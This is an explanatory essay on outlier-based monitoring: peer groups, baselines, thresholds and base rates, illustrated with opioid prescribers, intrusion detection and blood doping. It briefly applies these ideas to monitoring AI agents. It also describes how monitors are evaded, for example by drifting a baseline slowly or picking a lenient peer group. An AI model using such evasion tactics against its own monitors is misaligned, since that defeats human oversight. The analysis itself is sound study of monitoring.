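# Outlier-based monitoring and the honest actors it flags

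## What it means to treat the unusual as suspect

Outlier-based monitoring compares each person, account or machine with others like it, or with its own past, and treats a large departure as a possible sign of wrongdoing. Computer scientists usually call this anomaly detection. Health insurers use it on doctors, banks on card payments, online platforms on accounts and security teams on network traffic. It is also an obvious way to monitor AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks in many steps. The method catches some wrongdoers but also flags people whose work is unusual for good reasons.

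A hospice doctor, for example, prescribes a lot of opioids because her patients are dying and many of them are in pain. If an insurer ranks the doctors in her area by opioid prescribing, she comes out far above the family doctors who fill most of the list, even though she has done nothing wrong. OpenPrescriber's *Hospice and Palliative Care* (2026), a page on an unofficial site built from 2023 records of Medicare (the US public insurance programme for older people), puts the average opioid prescribing rate in her specialty at 39.5%. The page labels that figure "significantly elevated" and also includes a reminder that statistical patterns are not accusations.

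Family doctors are an odd comparison group for a hospice doctor. The 2016 US opioid guideline was written for primary care and concerned pain outside active cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care, according to *Proposed Opioid Overutilization Criteria Modifications* (2017) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Family doctors' prescribing has also changed. *Opioid Prescribing Has Significantly Decreased in Primary Care* (Pristell, Byun and Huffstetler, 2024) counted the days of opioids that Medicare prescribers supplied. The total for primary care physicians fell from 1.03 billion days in 2013 to 620 million in 2020, while the total for all other specialties fell only from 511 million to 464 million. These are totals and not figures per doctor, but a hospice doctor who changed nothing in those years may well have drifted further from the family doctors as their prescribing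 fell.

### The terms

An *outlier* is an actor or action whose measured value lies far from those of its comparison group. An *honest outlier*, such as the hospice doctor, is unusual for a legitimate reason. Her *peer group* is the set of actors the monitor compares her with, and she might look ordinary if that group were other hospice doctors. A *baseline* is the record of past or typical behaviour that a monitor treats as normal, and it can come from the peer group or from the actor's own history. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) deliberately write "baseline" where others write "normal". This is a good habit because a record of what usually happens can include wrongdoing.

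A monitor raises a *flag* when a value passes a *threshold*. The flag is a signal that someone should take a look, not a finding of wrongdoing. A *false flag* is a flag on an innocent actor or action. The measurement behind a false flag can be accurate. The hospice doctor, for example, really does prescribe far more opioids than the family doctors do. Any mistake lies in what someone concludes from the number.

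The *false-flag rate* is the share of innocent actors or actions that the monitor flags. *Recall* is the share of wrongdoers or bad actions that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that fall on real wrongdoing. The *base rate* is the share of all actors or actions that are wrongful. When the base rate is low, a monitor can have poor precision even if its recall is high and its false-flag rate is low. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, give the example of a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-flag rate, working on traffic with one attack for every hundred harmless events. It raises 100 false flags for every 99 true ones, so about half of its flags are false.

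### Denning's premise

The method took its modern form in computer security. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper "An Intrusion-Detection Model" describes a model that uses a computer's audit records of who did what to build a statistical profile of each user's expected behaviour. The profile gives more weight to recent behaviour so that it can follow a change of habits. When new activity departs too far from the profile, the model reports an anomaly, so it can detect an attack that nobody has described in advance. Denning reasoned that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally. An intruder with a stolen password, for instance, might log in at a time or from a place that is unusual for the account's owner.

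Denning ended with several open questions, and Gates and Taylor quote two of them. The first, about soundness, is whether the method can distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes. The second, about completeness, is whether it detects most intrusions or misses a large share. Gates and Taylor complained that after nineteen years the field had built a great deal on Denning's premise without trying to answer either question.

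### From rare to suspicious, and from suspicious to guilty

Denning's premise is that wrongdoing looks abnormal. Outlier-based monitoring relies on the reverse, that abnormal behavior indicates wrongdoing. Gates and Taylor point out that many researchers simply assumed this as well, and it doesn't follow from the premise. For example, hospice doctors tend to prescribe many opioids, but this tells you very little about how many heavy prescribers work in hospices.

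The backward reasoning contains two separate inferences. The first is that a doctor who is far from the others is suspicious, so somebody should look at her. The second is that a doctor somebody had reason to look at is probably guilty of something.

Unusual behaviour, in whatever the monitor measures, is grounds for suspicion only if it is more common among wrongdoers than among innocent people. This can be true even if some attacks look ordinary and many honest people look odd. Whether it is true in a given case is a factual question, and the condition may fail in several ways.

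Wrongdoers may not stand out. Attackers can spread their activity over time, keep its volume low or imitate ordinary use, as *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes, so no single event looks strange. Wrongdoing may also be too common to count as unusual. Gates and Taylor cite traffic logs from one arbitrarily chosen day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, when 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. These scans made up about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. If scanning counts as an attack, attacks were the norm that day. Gates and Taylor suggest, perhaps half-jokingly, that anomaly detection might be better at picking out the legitimate traffic. A monitor that learns its baseline from such a network can learn to treat malicious activity as normal. *An Empirical Evaluation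 of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists this risk alongside frequent false flags.

Some honest behaviour looks stranger than dishonest behaviour. Gates and Taylor cite a 1990 study that traced anomalies on a university department's network to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project, none of which was an attack. A 2005 study found eight classes of anomaly in network traffic, only four of which were potentially malicious.

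Unusual activity can even be less likely to be malicious than ordinary activity. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) tested a language model trained only on harmless log entries. Each new entry's abnormality score measured how badly the model predicted it. On one test set, harmless entries tended to score higher than malicious ones, so flagging the most ordinary entries would have caught more attacks than flagging the most abnormal. The likely cause was a large volume of harmless activity that appeared only in that test set. An earlier detector showed a similar reversal, so the problem does not seem limited to one system.

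Some researchers therefore require more than rarity before they call an event suspicious. *Should I Raise The Red Flag* (2019) proposes that the event must be highly distinct or belong to a cluster nobody has observed before, and that it must also persist or lie close to earlier suspicious cases. The extra conditions are meant to screen out noise, and they probably do. They would not help the hospice doctor, because she is unusual every month and her numbers may well resemble those of a doctor who sells prescriptions.

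Moving from suspicion to guilt requires a definition of wrongdoing that comes from outside the measurements. Gates and Taylor use the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site may forbid and a university may regard as ordinary. The same traffic, with the same score, would be a violation only at the military site. The step also requires facts about the particular case that fit a dishonest explanation better than an honest one. For the doctor, these would include her patients' diagnoses and whether she examined them, but not her rank on the list, since the rank is what needs to be explained.

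Someone has to investigate a flag to find out what it means. Gates and Taylor doubted that network administrators had the ability, time or interest to work out what an unknown anomaly meant when they already had plenty of known threats to deal with. If nobody investigates, people can start to treat the flag itself as proof of wrongdoing.

### The case for the method

Outlier-based monitoring has lasted nearly forty years, for good reason. It works without examples of past wrongdoing, which are often hard to get. In network security, *GESR* (Xu et al., 2026) describes labelled attacks as scarce, delayed and often incomplete. An organisation that has just opened a new service may have no confirmed abuse to learn from, but it will soon have a record of ordinary use.

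The method can also find kinds of wrongdoing that nobody has described. *IDSForge* (2026) explains that a detector that models only harmless traffic can flag new types of attack. This matters more when the wrongdoers adapt. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argues that people who misuse a system have reason to try something new, because familiar misuse is much easier to spot and stop. A monitor that detects only known methods will tend to miss people who have studied how it works.

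Outlier monitoring also helps a small staff decide where to look first. Xu et al. say that analysts need a detector that ranks a few suspicious machines at the top of the list without overwhelming analysts with false flags. Similarly, if an insurer has ten thousand doctors and enough investigators to examine twenty, examining the twenty most unusual is better than examining twenty at random, provided unusual doctors are even somewhat more likely to be dishonest. This use of the monitor relies only on the inference from rare to suspicious. Investigators determine whether a doctor is actually dishonest, and the harm to an honest outlier is limited to the burden of being examined. This is the strongest case for treating the unusual as suspect, but it weakens as soon as the flag itself carries a penalty.

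### Deviation, written rules and learned examples

Two other ways to look for wrongdoing are common. One is to write rules. An insurer can flag any prescription in the name of a patient who has died, and a security team can flag any event that matches the signature of a known attack. Each flag comes with a reason, which makes it easier to check and contest, but somebody has to think of the rule first. The other way is to train a classifier on past cases that people have labelled honest or dishonest. The classifier can detect combinations of signs that no one would write down as a rule, but it needs the labels and mostly finds more of what they already cover.

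A rule about dead patients never flags the hospice doctor. A classifier might learn to distinguish her from a doctor who sells prescriptions if its training cases included enough hospice doctors. A monitor that measures only deviation from a peer group of family doctors will flag her every time.

*From Noise to Signal* contrasts two ready-made tools: Wazuh, which works mainly from predefined rules, and OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, which looks for statistical departures from past behaviour. Rules can also raise many false flags. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran several kinds of detector on a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. Simple signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false flags a day. When limited to 100 false flags a day, they found 1%. Other detectors that raised a flag on a single signal found many attacks only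 by raising hundreds or thousands of false flags a day. Canale found 49% of the attacks, with no more than ten false flags a day, by adding up weak signals about the same person or machine and giving more weight to those that seldom fire. Looking for deviations still helped with one kind of bulk data theft, which escaped detection until Canale added a baseline for each user, data table and hour. The simulated network has unusually complete logs, so results on a real network would probably be worse.

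In their 2010 paper "Outside the Closed World", the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known argument against relying on deviation. They had noticed that operators hardly used anomaly detectors built on machine learning, despite years of research. They argued that this was because machine learning is good at finding things similar to what it has already seen. A spam filter works well because it learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and then has to recognise whatever is unlike it, a task that suits machine learning less well. Detecting attacks is harder still because network traffic varies enormously, mistakes can have serious consequences and good test data is hard to get. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that activity is abnormal and telling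 the operator what it means, including whether it is an attack or harmless.

Goldschmidt and Chudá find that most of these problems persist, and report that only a fraction of real monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. Some of this reflects bad data and slow adoption, which could improve. The semantic gap looks harder to fix, because a better model of ordinary activity still wouldn't explain why somebody departed from it. Gates and Taylor had already proposed first deciding which bad acts matter, then working out which of their features would look unusual and watching for those.

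Many designs now combine anomaly detection with matching against known attacks. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a design in which one model checks whether a login is unusual for its baseline, and a second model or a set of rules checks whether it matches a known kind of attack. The system responds to a match according to the kind of attack, and it also responds to logins that are unusual but match nothing, to avoid missing a new threat. Both checks miss an attack that looks ordinary and fits no known pattern. An honest outlier usually ends up among the logins that are unusual but match nothing, along with the new attacks the design is meant to catch.

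## Choosing whom to compare with

Whether the hospice doctor looks unusual depends on which doctors the monitor compares her with, so anyone building a monitor has to choose a peer group before choosing a threshold.

### A register of 10,000 doctors

Suppose a monitor tracks only the share of each doctor's patients who are on high-dose opioids. The medical register it covers has 9,800 general doctors, whose shares average 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. (The standard deviation measures spread. If values follow a bell curve, as this example assumes, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average and nearly all within three.) Another 150 doctors are palliative specialists, who average 40% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The last 50 sell prescriptions and average 25%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The people running the monitor don't know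 which doctors these 50 are.

With a single 15% threshold for everyone, the monitor flags 42 of the 50 sellers and almost none of the general doctors. It also flags all, or all but one, of the 150 specialists, so its precision is only 22% (42 of 192 flags).

Many monitors use a standard formula that flags anyone more than three standard deviations above the average. On this register, that makes things worse. The specialists raise the average and greatly widen the spread, which puts the threshold at about 21%. The monitor now misses 17 sellers and still flags 149 specialists.

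If specialists have a separate threshold of 64%, which is three standard deviations above their own average, and everyone else keeps the 15% threshold, the monitor still catches 42 sellers. On average, it flags fewer than one honest specialist, so precision rises to about 99%.

This assumes that every seller is registered as a general doctor. If five are registered as palliative doctors instead, all five go unflagged, and the number of missed sellers rises from 8 to 12. A seller at 25% looks like a rather cautious specialist. Lowering the specialists' threshold would not help much, since a threshold of 25% would catch only about half of the hidden sellers and flag 97% of honest specialists.

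| Comparison | Sellers flagged | Sellers missed | Specialists flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 15% | 42 | 8 | 150 | 22% |
| Three standard deviations above the whole register's average | 33 | 17 | 149 | 18% |
| Separate threshold of 64% for specialists | 42 | 8 | fewer than 1 | 99% |
| The same, with 5 sellers registered as specialists | 38 | 12 | fewer than 1 | 99% |

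Missing four more sellers may be acceptable if it means leaving 150 honest doctors alone. But monitoring could miss more of them once sellers learn that palliative doctors have a threshold of 64%, which gives them a good reason to register as palliative doctors. Precision would stay high for a long time while recall fell, so someone who watched only precision might not notice.

### Broad groups, narrow groups and tiny ones

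Real specialties differ by as much as the invented ones. *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume* gives figures for opioids dispensed under Medicare in 2013 and 2014. In its comparison groups, doctors in anaesthesiology and pain management averaged about 33,000 daily doses a year and neurologists about 3,000. A monitor that pooled these two specialties would mostly detect which doctors specialize in treating pain.

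Narrower groups remove differences of this kind, but they do not necessarily make flags rare. *Design and Implementation of an Opioid Scorecard for Hospital System–Wide Peer Comparison* describes a hospital system that compared 2,034 opioid prescribers with others in their own specialty. It used five measures, and each extra measure gives an honest doctor another chance to be an outlier. Of the 2,034 prescribers, 386 (19%) were outliers on at least one measure.

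The hospital system had 68 specialties, so the average group had only 30 prescribers. Small groups are poor for comparison because one extreme member shifts the average and widens the spread, which makes him look less extreme. In a group of *n* people, nobody can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the group's average if his own value is included in the calculation. For a group of ten this limit is 2.85, so a rule that flags people at three standard deviations can never flag anyone in that group. Leaving each doctor out of his own comparison removes the limit, but the norm then rests on nine people. *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics* uses medians and percentiles, which one extreme value can't move far, with special handling for small samples. If a doctor is the only one of her kind in a region, there is no local norm, so the sensible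 options are to find her peers elsewhere or to have a person review her work.

Doctors with few patients are also more likely to be flagged by chance. If a general doctor has 20 patients, and each has a 5% chance of needing high doses, the doctor has about a 1.6% chance of exceeding the 15% threshold by luck. With 500 patients, the chance is practically zero. A funnel plot accounts for this by plotting each doctor's rate against the number of patients and drawing limits that are wider for smaller practices. Hirsch, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots*, studied this method on prescriptions written by neurologists and psychiatrists in the German state of Saarland. They also used mixed-effects models, which pull the estimate for a doctor with little data towards the group average.

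### Who says what a doctor's specialty is

The monitor missed the five hidden sellers because it took their specialty from the register. If doctors can declare their own specialty, a dishonest one can choose the peer group in which he looks most ordinary. Checking certificates makes this harder, but a certificate records a doctor's training, not her current work. A general doctor who has gradually taken on most of her town's dying patients has no palliative certificate, and a certified specialist can still sell prescriptions.

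Another option is to use the data to choose the peers. Some banks, for instance, compare an account with others that have behaved like it in the past. This avoids false labels, but it can become circular. If a monitor groups doctors by how many opioids they prescribe, it will put those who sell prescriptions among the specialists, and everyone will look normal. It is better to group doctors by something that gives them a legitimate reason to prescribe differently and that they cannot easily fake, such as how many of their patients die within the year.

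### Adjusting for case mix

A doctor's specialty only roughly indicates what kind of patients she has, which is what matters for the comparison. Case-mix adjustment uses the patients directly instead of sorting doctors into groups. The monitor calculates each doctor's expected share, given her patients, and flags her if her actual share is far from it.

The usual tool is regression, which finds the equation that best predicts the doctors' shares from facts about their patients. Suppose that on the invented register 4% of ordinary patients and 44% of palliative patients are on high doses. The equation would then be roughly:

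expected share = 4% + 0.4 × (percentage of patients in palliative care)

A general doctor with 2.5% of her patients in palliative care has an expected share of 5%, and a specialist with 90% has an expected share of 40%. The small-town doctor with 30% has an expected share of 16%, so if her real share is 18%, the gap is only 2 points. Both the single threshold of 15% and the separate thresholds would have flagged her, the latter because she counts as a general doctor. A seller with a share of 25% and few palliative patients has a gap of 20 points. The monitor compares each gap with the usual size of such gaps and flags the largest.

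The adjustment depends on accurate and complete records. If the seller records half his patients as palliative, his expected share rises to 24% and his gap shrinks to one point. A doctor who takes colleagues' most difficult pain patients will have a large gap if the records don't show referrals. Adding more facts can also make the adjustment worse. If sellers tend to have many patients who pay cash and travel a long way, an equation that includes cash and distance will predict a high share for them and shrink the gap that is supposed to reveal them.

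*A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index* cites large studies in which primary-care doctors still differed substantially after case-mix adjustment. The remaining differences include the effects of anything the records missed, whether the cause was honest or not. The paper draws on the distinction between warranted and unwarranted variation, and treats a high score on its index as a sign of concentration rather than of a violation.

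### When most of the peers are cheating

The 50 sellers make up only half a percent of the register, so they barely affect what counts as normal. In a small group, sellers can be the majority and so determine what counts as normal. Suppose a chain of pain clinics employs 20 doctors, of whom 19 sell prescriptions and have 45% of their patients on high doses. The twentieth is honest and has 15%. The average is 43.5%, and the honest doctor is more than four standard deviations below it. A monitor that flags departures in both directions would flag only the honest doctor, while one that flags only high values would flag no one.

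Professional cycling may have been in this position in the 1990s. Riders were injecting erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. *BLOOD TESTING FOR PROFESSIONAL CYCLISTS* (Martin, Ashenden and colleagues, 1997) cites a press summary of a dossier by the Italian physiologist Sandro Donati, which put the share of professionals using EPO at 60–70%. Some of the people the dossier implicated denied the allegations. If the figure was even roughly right, a monitor that compared the riders with each other would have classed doped blood as normal.

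Comparing members of such a group with each other cannot solve the problem, so the norm has to come from somewhere else, such as a different population, an earlier period or a written standard. Cycling, for example, took its norm from the general population.

### Cycling's 50% limit

In January 1997 the UCI, cycling's world federation, agreed with teams and riders' representatives to limit men's haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, to 50%. In an account published by USADA, the US anti-doping agency, the UCI explained that laboratories could not distinguish injected EPO from the natural hormone. A blood limit let the UCI act without such a test. Martin and colleagues report that the first proposal was 53%, three standard deviations above the average for a normal population, and that the UCI lowered it to 50% to get all the team delegates to agree.

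Martin and colleagues thought the 50% limit was too strict. They looked at 360 samples, believed to be clean, that the Australian Institute of Sport had taken from leading road cyclists between 1987 and 1996. Ten of the samples, or 2.8%, were at 50% or more. Across a larger set of Australian athletes, the share of tests above 50% ranged from 0.3% in netball to 25.7% in weightlifting. Martin and colleagues also calculated that a cyclist who measured 49% while sitting could reach 50.5% after standing for half an hour, because fluid leaves the blood vessels. The UCI tried to control for such changes by testing riders seated, in the morning and before breakfast.

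The share above the limit is much higher when the comparison group is other cyclists. *Haemoglobin, haematocrit and red blood cell indices in elite cyclists* (2000) found that 10.3% of samples from 1978 to 1987 were above it. Most or all of those samples were taken before EPO was on sale as a drug.

How suspicious the early results look depends on which clean cyclists they are compared with. At the Paris–Nice race in 1997, three of the 20 riders tested were above the 50% limit. If clean cyclists exceed the limit as often as the Australians did, three or more out of 20 would do so by chance about one time in 50. At the rate in the older samples, this would happen about one time in three.

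The UCI's president called the test a health check and said that a high value did not imply EPO use. The three riders still had to stay out of competition for 15 days and pay a fine of 1,000 Swiss francs each, and their teams faced fines of 10,000. Because the same limit applied to every rider, one with a natural haematocrit of 42% could inject enough EPO to reach 49% and still pass.

Riders with naturally high values could get an exemption, but sometimes only after they had missed a race. Dopeology's *Cioni violation* records that the cyclist Dario Cioni could not start the 2004 world championship road race because he was over the limit. After tests in Lausanne, he received a backdated exemption for a naturally high level.

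An exemption also requires that someone can show the value is natural. Nobody could do this for the Finnish cross-country skier Eero Mäntyranta when he won two gold medals at the 1964 Winter Olympics. MIT News' *Whitehead finds answer to old puzzle* recounts that tests showed he had 15% more red cells than normal, and that some people accused him of blood doping without any evidence. About thirty years later, a group under the Helsinki geneticist Albert de la Chapelle found a mutation in his family that cuts off the end of the EPO receptor, including the part that switches off red cell production. *Truncated erythropoietin receptor causes dominantly inherited benign human erythrocytosis* (1993) reports the mutation in all 29 affected relatives studied and in none of the unaffected ones.

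According to McKernan's *A skier with gold medals in his blood* (1993), affected members of Mäntyranta's family averaged about 200 grams of haemoglobin (the protein in red cells that carries oxygen) per litre of blood, compared with a normal 150. The ski federation's limit for men by 1997 was 185, so a typical affected man would have failed the test every time. Before 1993, he could not have explained his high level. Mäntyranta himself tested positive for amphetamine in 1972 and later admitted taking hormones that were not yet banned, but neither fact explains his family's high haemoglobin.

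### Comparing an athlete with his own past

The main alternative to a peer group is the actor's own record. Mäntyranta's blood was far from other people's, but it had presumably always been that way. On the invented register, a monitor that flagged only changes would flag none of the 150 specialists, as long as their work stayed the same.

The athlete biological passport, introduced in 2009, applies this idea to sport by tracking an athlete's blood values over years. Krumm and Faiss (2021), in *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, explain that the limits for a first sample come from population averages and then adapt to the athlete with each new sample. This is Bayesian updating, which starts from a general expectation and revises it as new evidence comes in.

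A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Let the population average for haemoglobin be 150 grams per litre. Let athletes' personal averages differ from this with a standard deviation of 10, and let one athlete's samples vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. After *n* samples with an average of *x*, the best estimate of his personal average is

(150/10² + *nx*/5²) ÷ (1/10² + *n*/5²)

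This is a weighted average of the population's value and his own, and his own counts for more as *n* grows. Before he gives any samples, the range that should contain 99% of values runs from 121 to 179. After five samples averaging 170, it runs from 155 to 183. A new value of 150, the population average, would now raise a flag, while 181 would not. A member of Mäntyranta's family with a steady 200 would be outside the range at the first test, but after five samples at that level the range would be about 184 to 212.

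The real model also takes account of sex, age, type of sport, altitude and other factors, as *Athlete biological passport* describes. Its two main markers are haemoglobin and the OFF-score, which is haemoglobin minus 60 times the square root of the percentage of reticulocytes (young red cells). The score helps because doping disturbs the balance between old and young cells. In one experiment that Krumm and Faiss review, researchers removed a fifth of each volunteer's blood. A day later, haemoglobin was down 14% and reticulocytes were up 45%, as the body replaced the lost cells. For someone starting at 150 grams and 1% reticulocytes, those changes would take the score from 90 to about 57.

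A value outside the 99% range is an "atypical passport finding". A specialist unit reviews it and may send it to three independent experts. According to the National Law Review, a reviewer can conclude that the profile is an extreme case of natural variation, that illness caused it, that it suggests doping but more tests are needed, or that it clearly shows doping. The unit can also refer a profile that the model did not flag. World Anti-Doping Agency rules reproduced by Play True Japan provide for a conference call and a joint expert report before anyone issues an adverse finding.

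According to *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, the passport has led to more than 180 findings of rule violations. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* describes it as better than population norms at both catching dopers and sparing clean athletes, but not very sensitive to small doses of EPO. In another experiment in Krumm and Faiss's review, ten volunteers received small EPO injections twice a week for up to 12 weeks, and none of their blood markers changed significantly.

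The 99% range shows how rarely an undoped athlete would produce a value outside it. The probability that an athlete with such a value has doped also depends on the base rate of doping. *Athlete biological passport* reproduces a scale that conflates the two, on which 99.8% or more means "practically proved doping".

A personal range can also make a harmless value look suspicious. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, which argues an athlete's case, reports that two of his 43 samples had haemoglobin outside his personal limits. Both values were within the population range, and one followed a legal blood donation.

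The case of Koki Ikeda, a Japanese race walker and Olympic silver medallist, depended on a similar question. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Ikeda Banned for Four Years* (2025) announced a ban based on his passport. The unit argued that he had withdrawn blood and put it back before the 2023 world championships. Ikeda's explanations, summarised in Sport Resolutions' *World Athletics v Koki Ikeda*, included gut bleeding caused by painkillers for a knee injury. The first tribunal rejected his defence. The Court of Arbitration for Sport lifted the ban in October 2026, according to the Japanese sports daily デイリースポーツ (*競歩・池田向希のドーピング違反による４年間資格停止処分取り消し*, 2026).

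*Koki Ikeda y el TAS* (Serrano, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. Several experts agreed that gut bleeding, the destruction of red cells during exercise and a shift in blood plasma could together explain the abnormal sample. Ikeda had also kept training that spring, though tired, which fitted a gradual loss of blood better than a large withdrawal. The model correctly detected a change in his blood, but blood loss from illness and deliberate withdrawal can affect the markers in much the same way. By the time of the ruling, Ikeda had been suspended for almost two years.

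### When the work itself changes

Comparing people with their own past protects those who have always been unusual, but it does much less for someone whose work has just changed. If a general doctor takes a post in a hospice, her share of patients on high doses might go from 5% to 40% in a month. She then looks worse compared with her own past than with any peer group, at least until somebody moves her into the right group. An AI agent given a new kind of task may depart just as sharply from its earlier runs.

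Athletes' blood values change with their workload too. In one study that Krumm and Faiss review, 11 competitive cyclists increased their training load by about 250% for a week. Their haemoglobin fell by 6% and their OFF-score by 16%, partly because their plasma volume grew. Among seven riders tested during a Tour de France, haemoglobin had fallen 12% by the nineteenth day. During such a race, a value that stays level may be more surprising than one that drops. Krumm and Faiss still consider the passport's approach fairly robust because natural variation is generally small, but they want the experts who read profiles to know its causes well.

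The opposite failure is missing a wrongdoer who never changes. A doctor who has sold prescriptions since his records began matches his own past. A wrongdoer can also move his baseline by changing slowly. Suppose a monitor compares each month with the average of the previous twelve and flags a rise of more than 8 points. A doctor who adds one point a month is never more than 6.5 points above that average, so he can go from 5% to 25% in 20 months without a flag. Denning's profiles would also rise with him, because they give extra weight to recent behaviour.

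Using both comparisons covers some of these gaps. The steady seller stands out from his peers, and the steady specialist doesn't stand out from her past. A doctor who has just moved to a hospice stands out in both comparisons until the monitor has a record of her new job. It could then compare her with other hospice doctors and start a new baseline. But a seller would also benefit from a new baseline, so someone should confirm the job with the hospice before resetting it.

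## Setting the threshold and counting the false flags

Once a monitor has a peer group, someone has to decide how far from that group a person must be to get flagged. Each of the usual rules depends on an assumption about how honest people vary or how many wrongdoers there are, and a wrong assumption can produce hundreds of false flags.

### Common thresholds

The three-standard-deviation rule comes from manufacturing, where Walter Shewhart developed the control chart to watch for changes in a production process. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues write in *Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance* (2001) that Shewhart favoured three standard deviations for a mixture of mathematical, empirical and practical reasons. He based his limits on how much a process varies over time, not on the spread within a fixed group.

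HQIP's *Detection and Management of Outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), British guidance on comparing hospitals and other health providers, classes a hospital more than two standard deviations from its expected result as an "alert" and one more than three away as an "alarm". If every hospital performed exactly as expected, about 95% would fall within the inner limits and 99.8% within the outer ones. The guidance treats these limits as a starting point and tells auditors to weigh the error of flagging a sound hospital against that of passing a bad one. It also warns that a hospital with very many patients can cross a limit because of a difference too small to matter clinically.

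Those percentages assume the values follow a bell curve. Prescription counts, payments and insurance claims are often right-skewed, meaning that most doctors have modest totals and a few have very large ones. A standard example of a right-skewed distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If those logarithms have a standard deviation (sigma) of 1, about 1.8% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.135% on a bell curve.

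Another common rule, the quartile fence, flags any doctor whose value is above the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. A quarter of doctors exceed the upper quartile, three quarters exceed the lower quartile, and the interquartile range is the distance between the two. Unlike the standard deviation, the quartiles hardly move when a few doctors are extreme.

On a bell curve, the fence flags about 0.35% of values. On the lognormal distribution with a median of 1, the quartiles are 0.51 and 1.96, which puts the fence at 1.96 + 1.5 × 1.45, or about 4.14. About 7.8% of values lie above it. The fence therefore flags 22 times as many people because of the shape of the data, even if all of them are honest. Taking logarithms before applying the fence brings the share back to 0.35%.

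A fixed percentile, such as "flag the top 5%", assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it sets the number of flags in advance. Out of 10,000 doctors, it always flags 500. If 50 doctors sell prescriptions, at least 450 of those flags are false, and if none do, all 500 are. If 1,000 were selling, the monitor would miss at least half of them. Even if all 500 flagged doctors cut their prescribing to the average, 500 others would take their places. The rule is still useful for rationing investigators' time.

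| Rule | Flags among 10,000 honest doctors, bell curve | Flags among 10,000 honest doctors, lognormal (sigma 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average plus two standard deviations | 228 | 370 |
| Average plus three standard deviations | 14 | 180 |
| Upper quartile plus 1.5 interquartile ranges | 35 | 776 |
| Top 5% | 500 | 500 |

### From the false-flag rate to precision

A simple formula shows how far a low base rate reduces precision. Suppose a monitor watches *N* doctors and the base rate is *b*. There are *bN* wrongdoers, and with recall *r* the monitor flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* doctors are innocent, and with a false-flag rate of *f* the monitor flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels out *N* and leaves

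precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 0.5% of 10,000 doctors are wrongdoers, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-flag rate flags 45 of the 50 wrongdoers and about 99.5 of the 9,950 innocent doctors. Its precision is 45 ÷ 144.5, or about 31%. So a monitor that leaves 99% of innocent doctors unflagged can still be wrong in more than two thirds of its flags.

Perfect recall, catching all 50 wrongdoers, would raise precision only to 33%, while cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise it to 82%. The base rate has just as large an effect. The original monitor's precision would be 83% if 5% of doctors were wrongdoers, but 4% if only 0.05% were. For the same reason, a detector for misbehaving AI agents can look excellent on a test set in which half the runs are bad, then raise mostly false flags in ordinary use, where bad runs are rare.

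The formula can also be written in terms of odds:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × (*r* ÷ *f*)

The ratio *r* ÷ *f* is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a wrongdoer than an innocent person. A flag is grounds for some suspicion if this ratio is above 1. But with a base rate of 0.5%, the ratio has to reach 199 before even half the flags are right. In the example it is only 90, so a flagged person is still probably innocent.

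In practice nobody knows the base rate, so an organisation can't use it to calculate precision. It can instead estimate precision by thoroughly investigating a random sample of its flags, if an investigation can tell who is innocent. Recall is harder to estimate, because that requires finding wrongdoers among the people the monitor never flagged.

### Testing the same people many times

The false-flag rate in the formula covers the whole monitor, which may run many tests. If each of five independent tests flags 1% of innocent doctors, an innocent doctor has a 95.1% chance (0.99⁵) of passing all five, so the monitor flags 4.9% of them. On the register of 10,000, that is about 488 false flags instead of 99.5, and precision can't exceed 10% even if the monitor catches every wrongdoer. If the monitor repeats the five tests every month and the results are independent from month to month, it will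 flag 45% of innocent doctors at least once in a year.

Real measures usually overlap, so the true figure is lower. A doctor with many patients on high doses probably also writes many prescriptions, so both measures tend to flag the same people. If five measures were perfectly correlated, together they would flag only 1% of innocent doctors. A cautious remedy is to divide the 1% among the five tests, so that each flags 0.2% of innocent doctors and the total stays close to 1%. The stricter thresholds will also miss some wrongdoers.

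The number of false flags grows with the number of indicators monitored. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes the methods that England's health regulator used to monitor more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths. If chance pushes one sound indicator in a thousand over the threshold, 200,000 sound indicators produce about 200 false flags.

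Their example from hospital infections shows how to interpret a smaller set. They looked at how much the rate of bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics, had changed at 168 hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals). Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, but chance alone would have put about 8.4 there. Only three fell outside the 99.8% limits.

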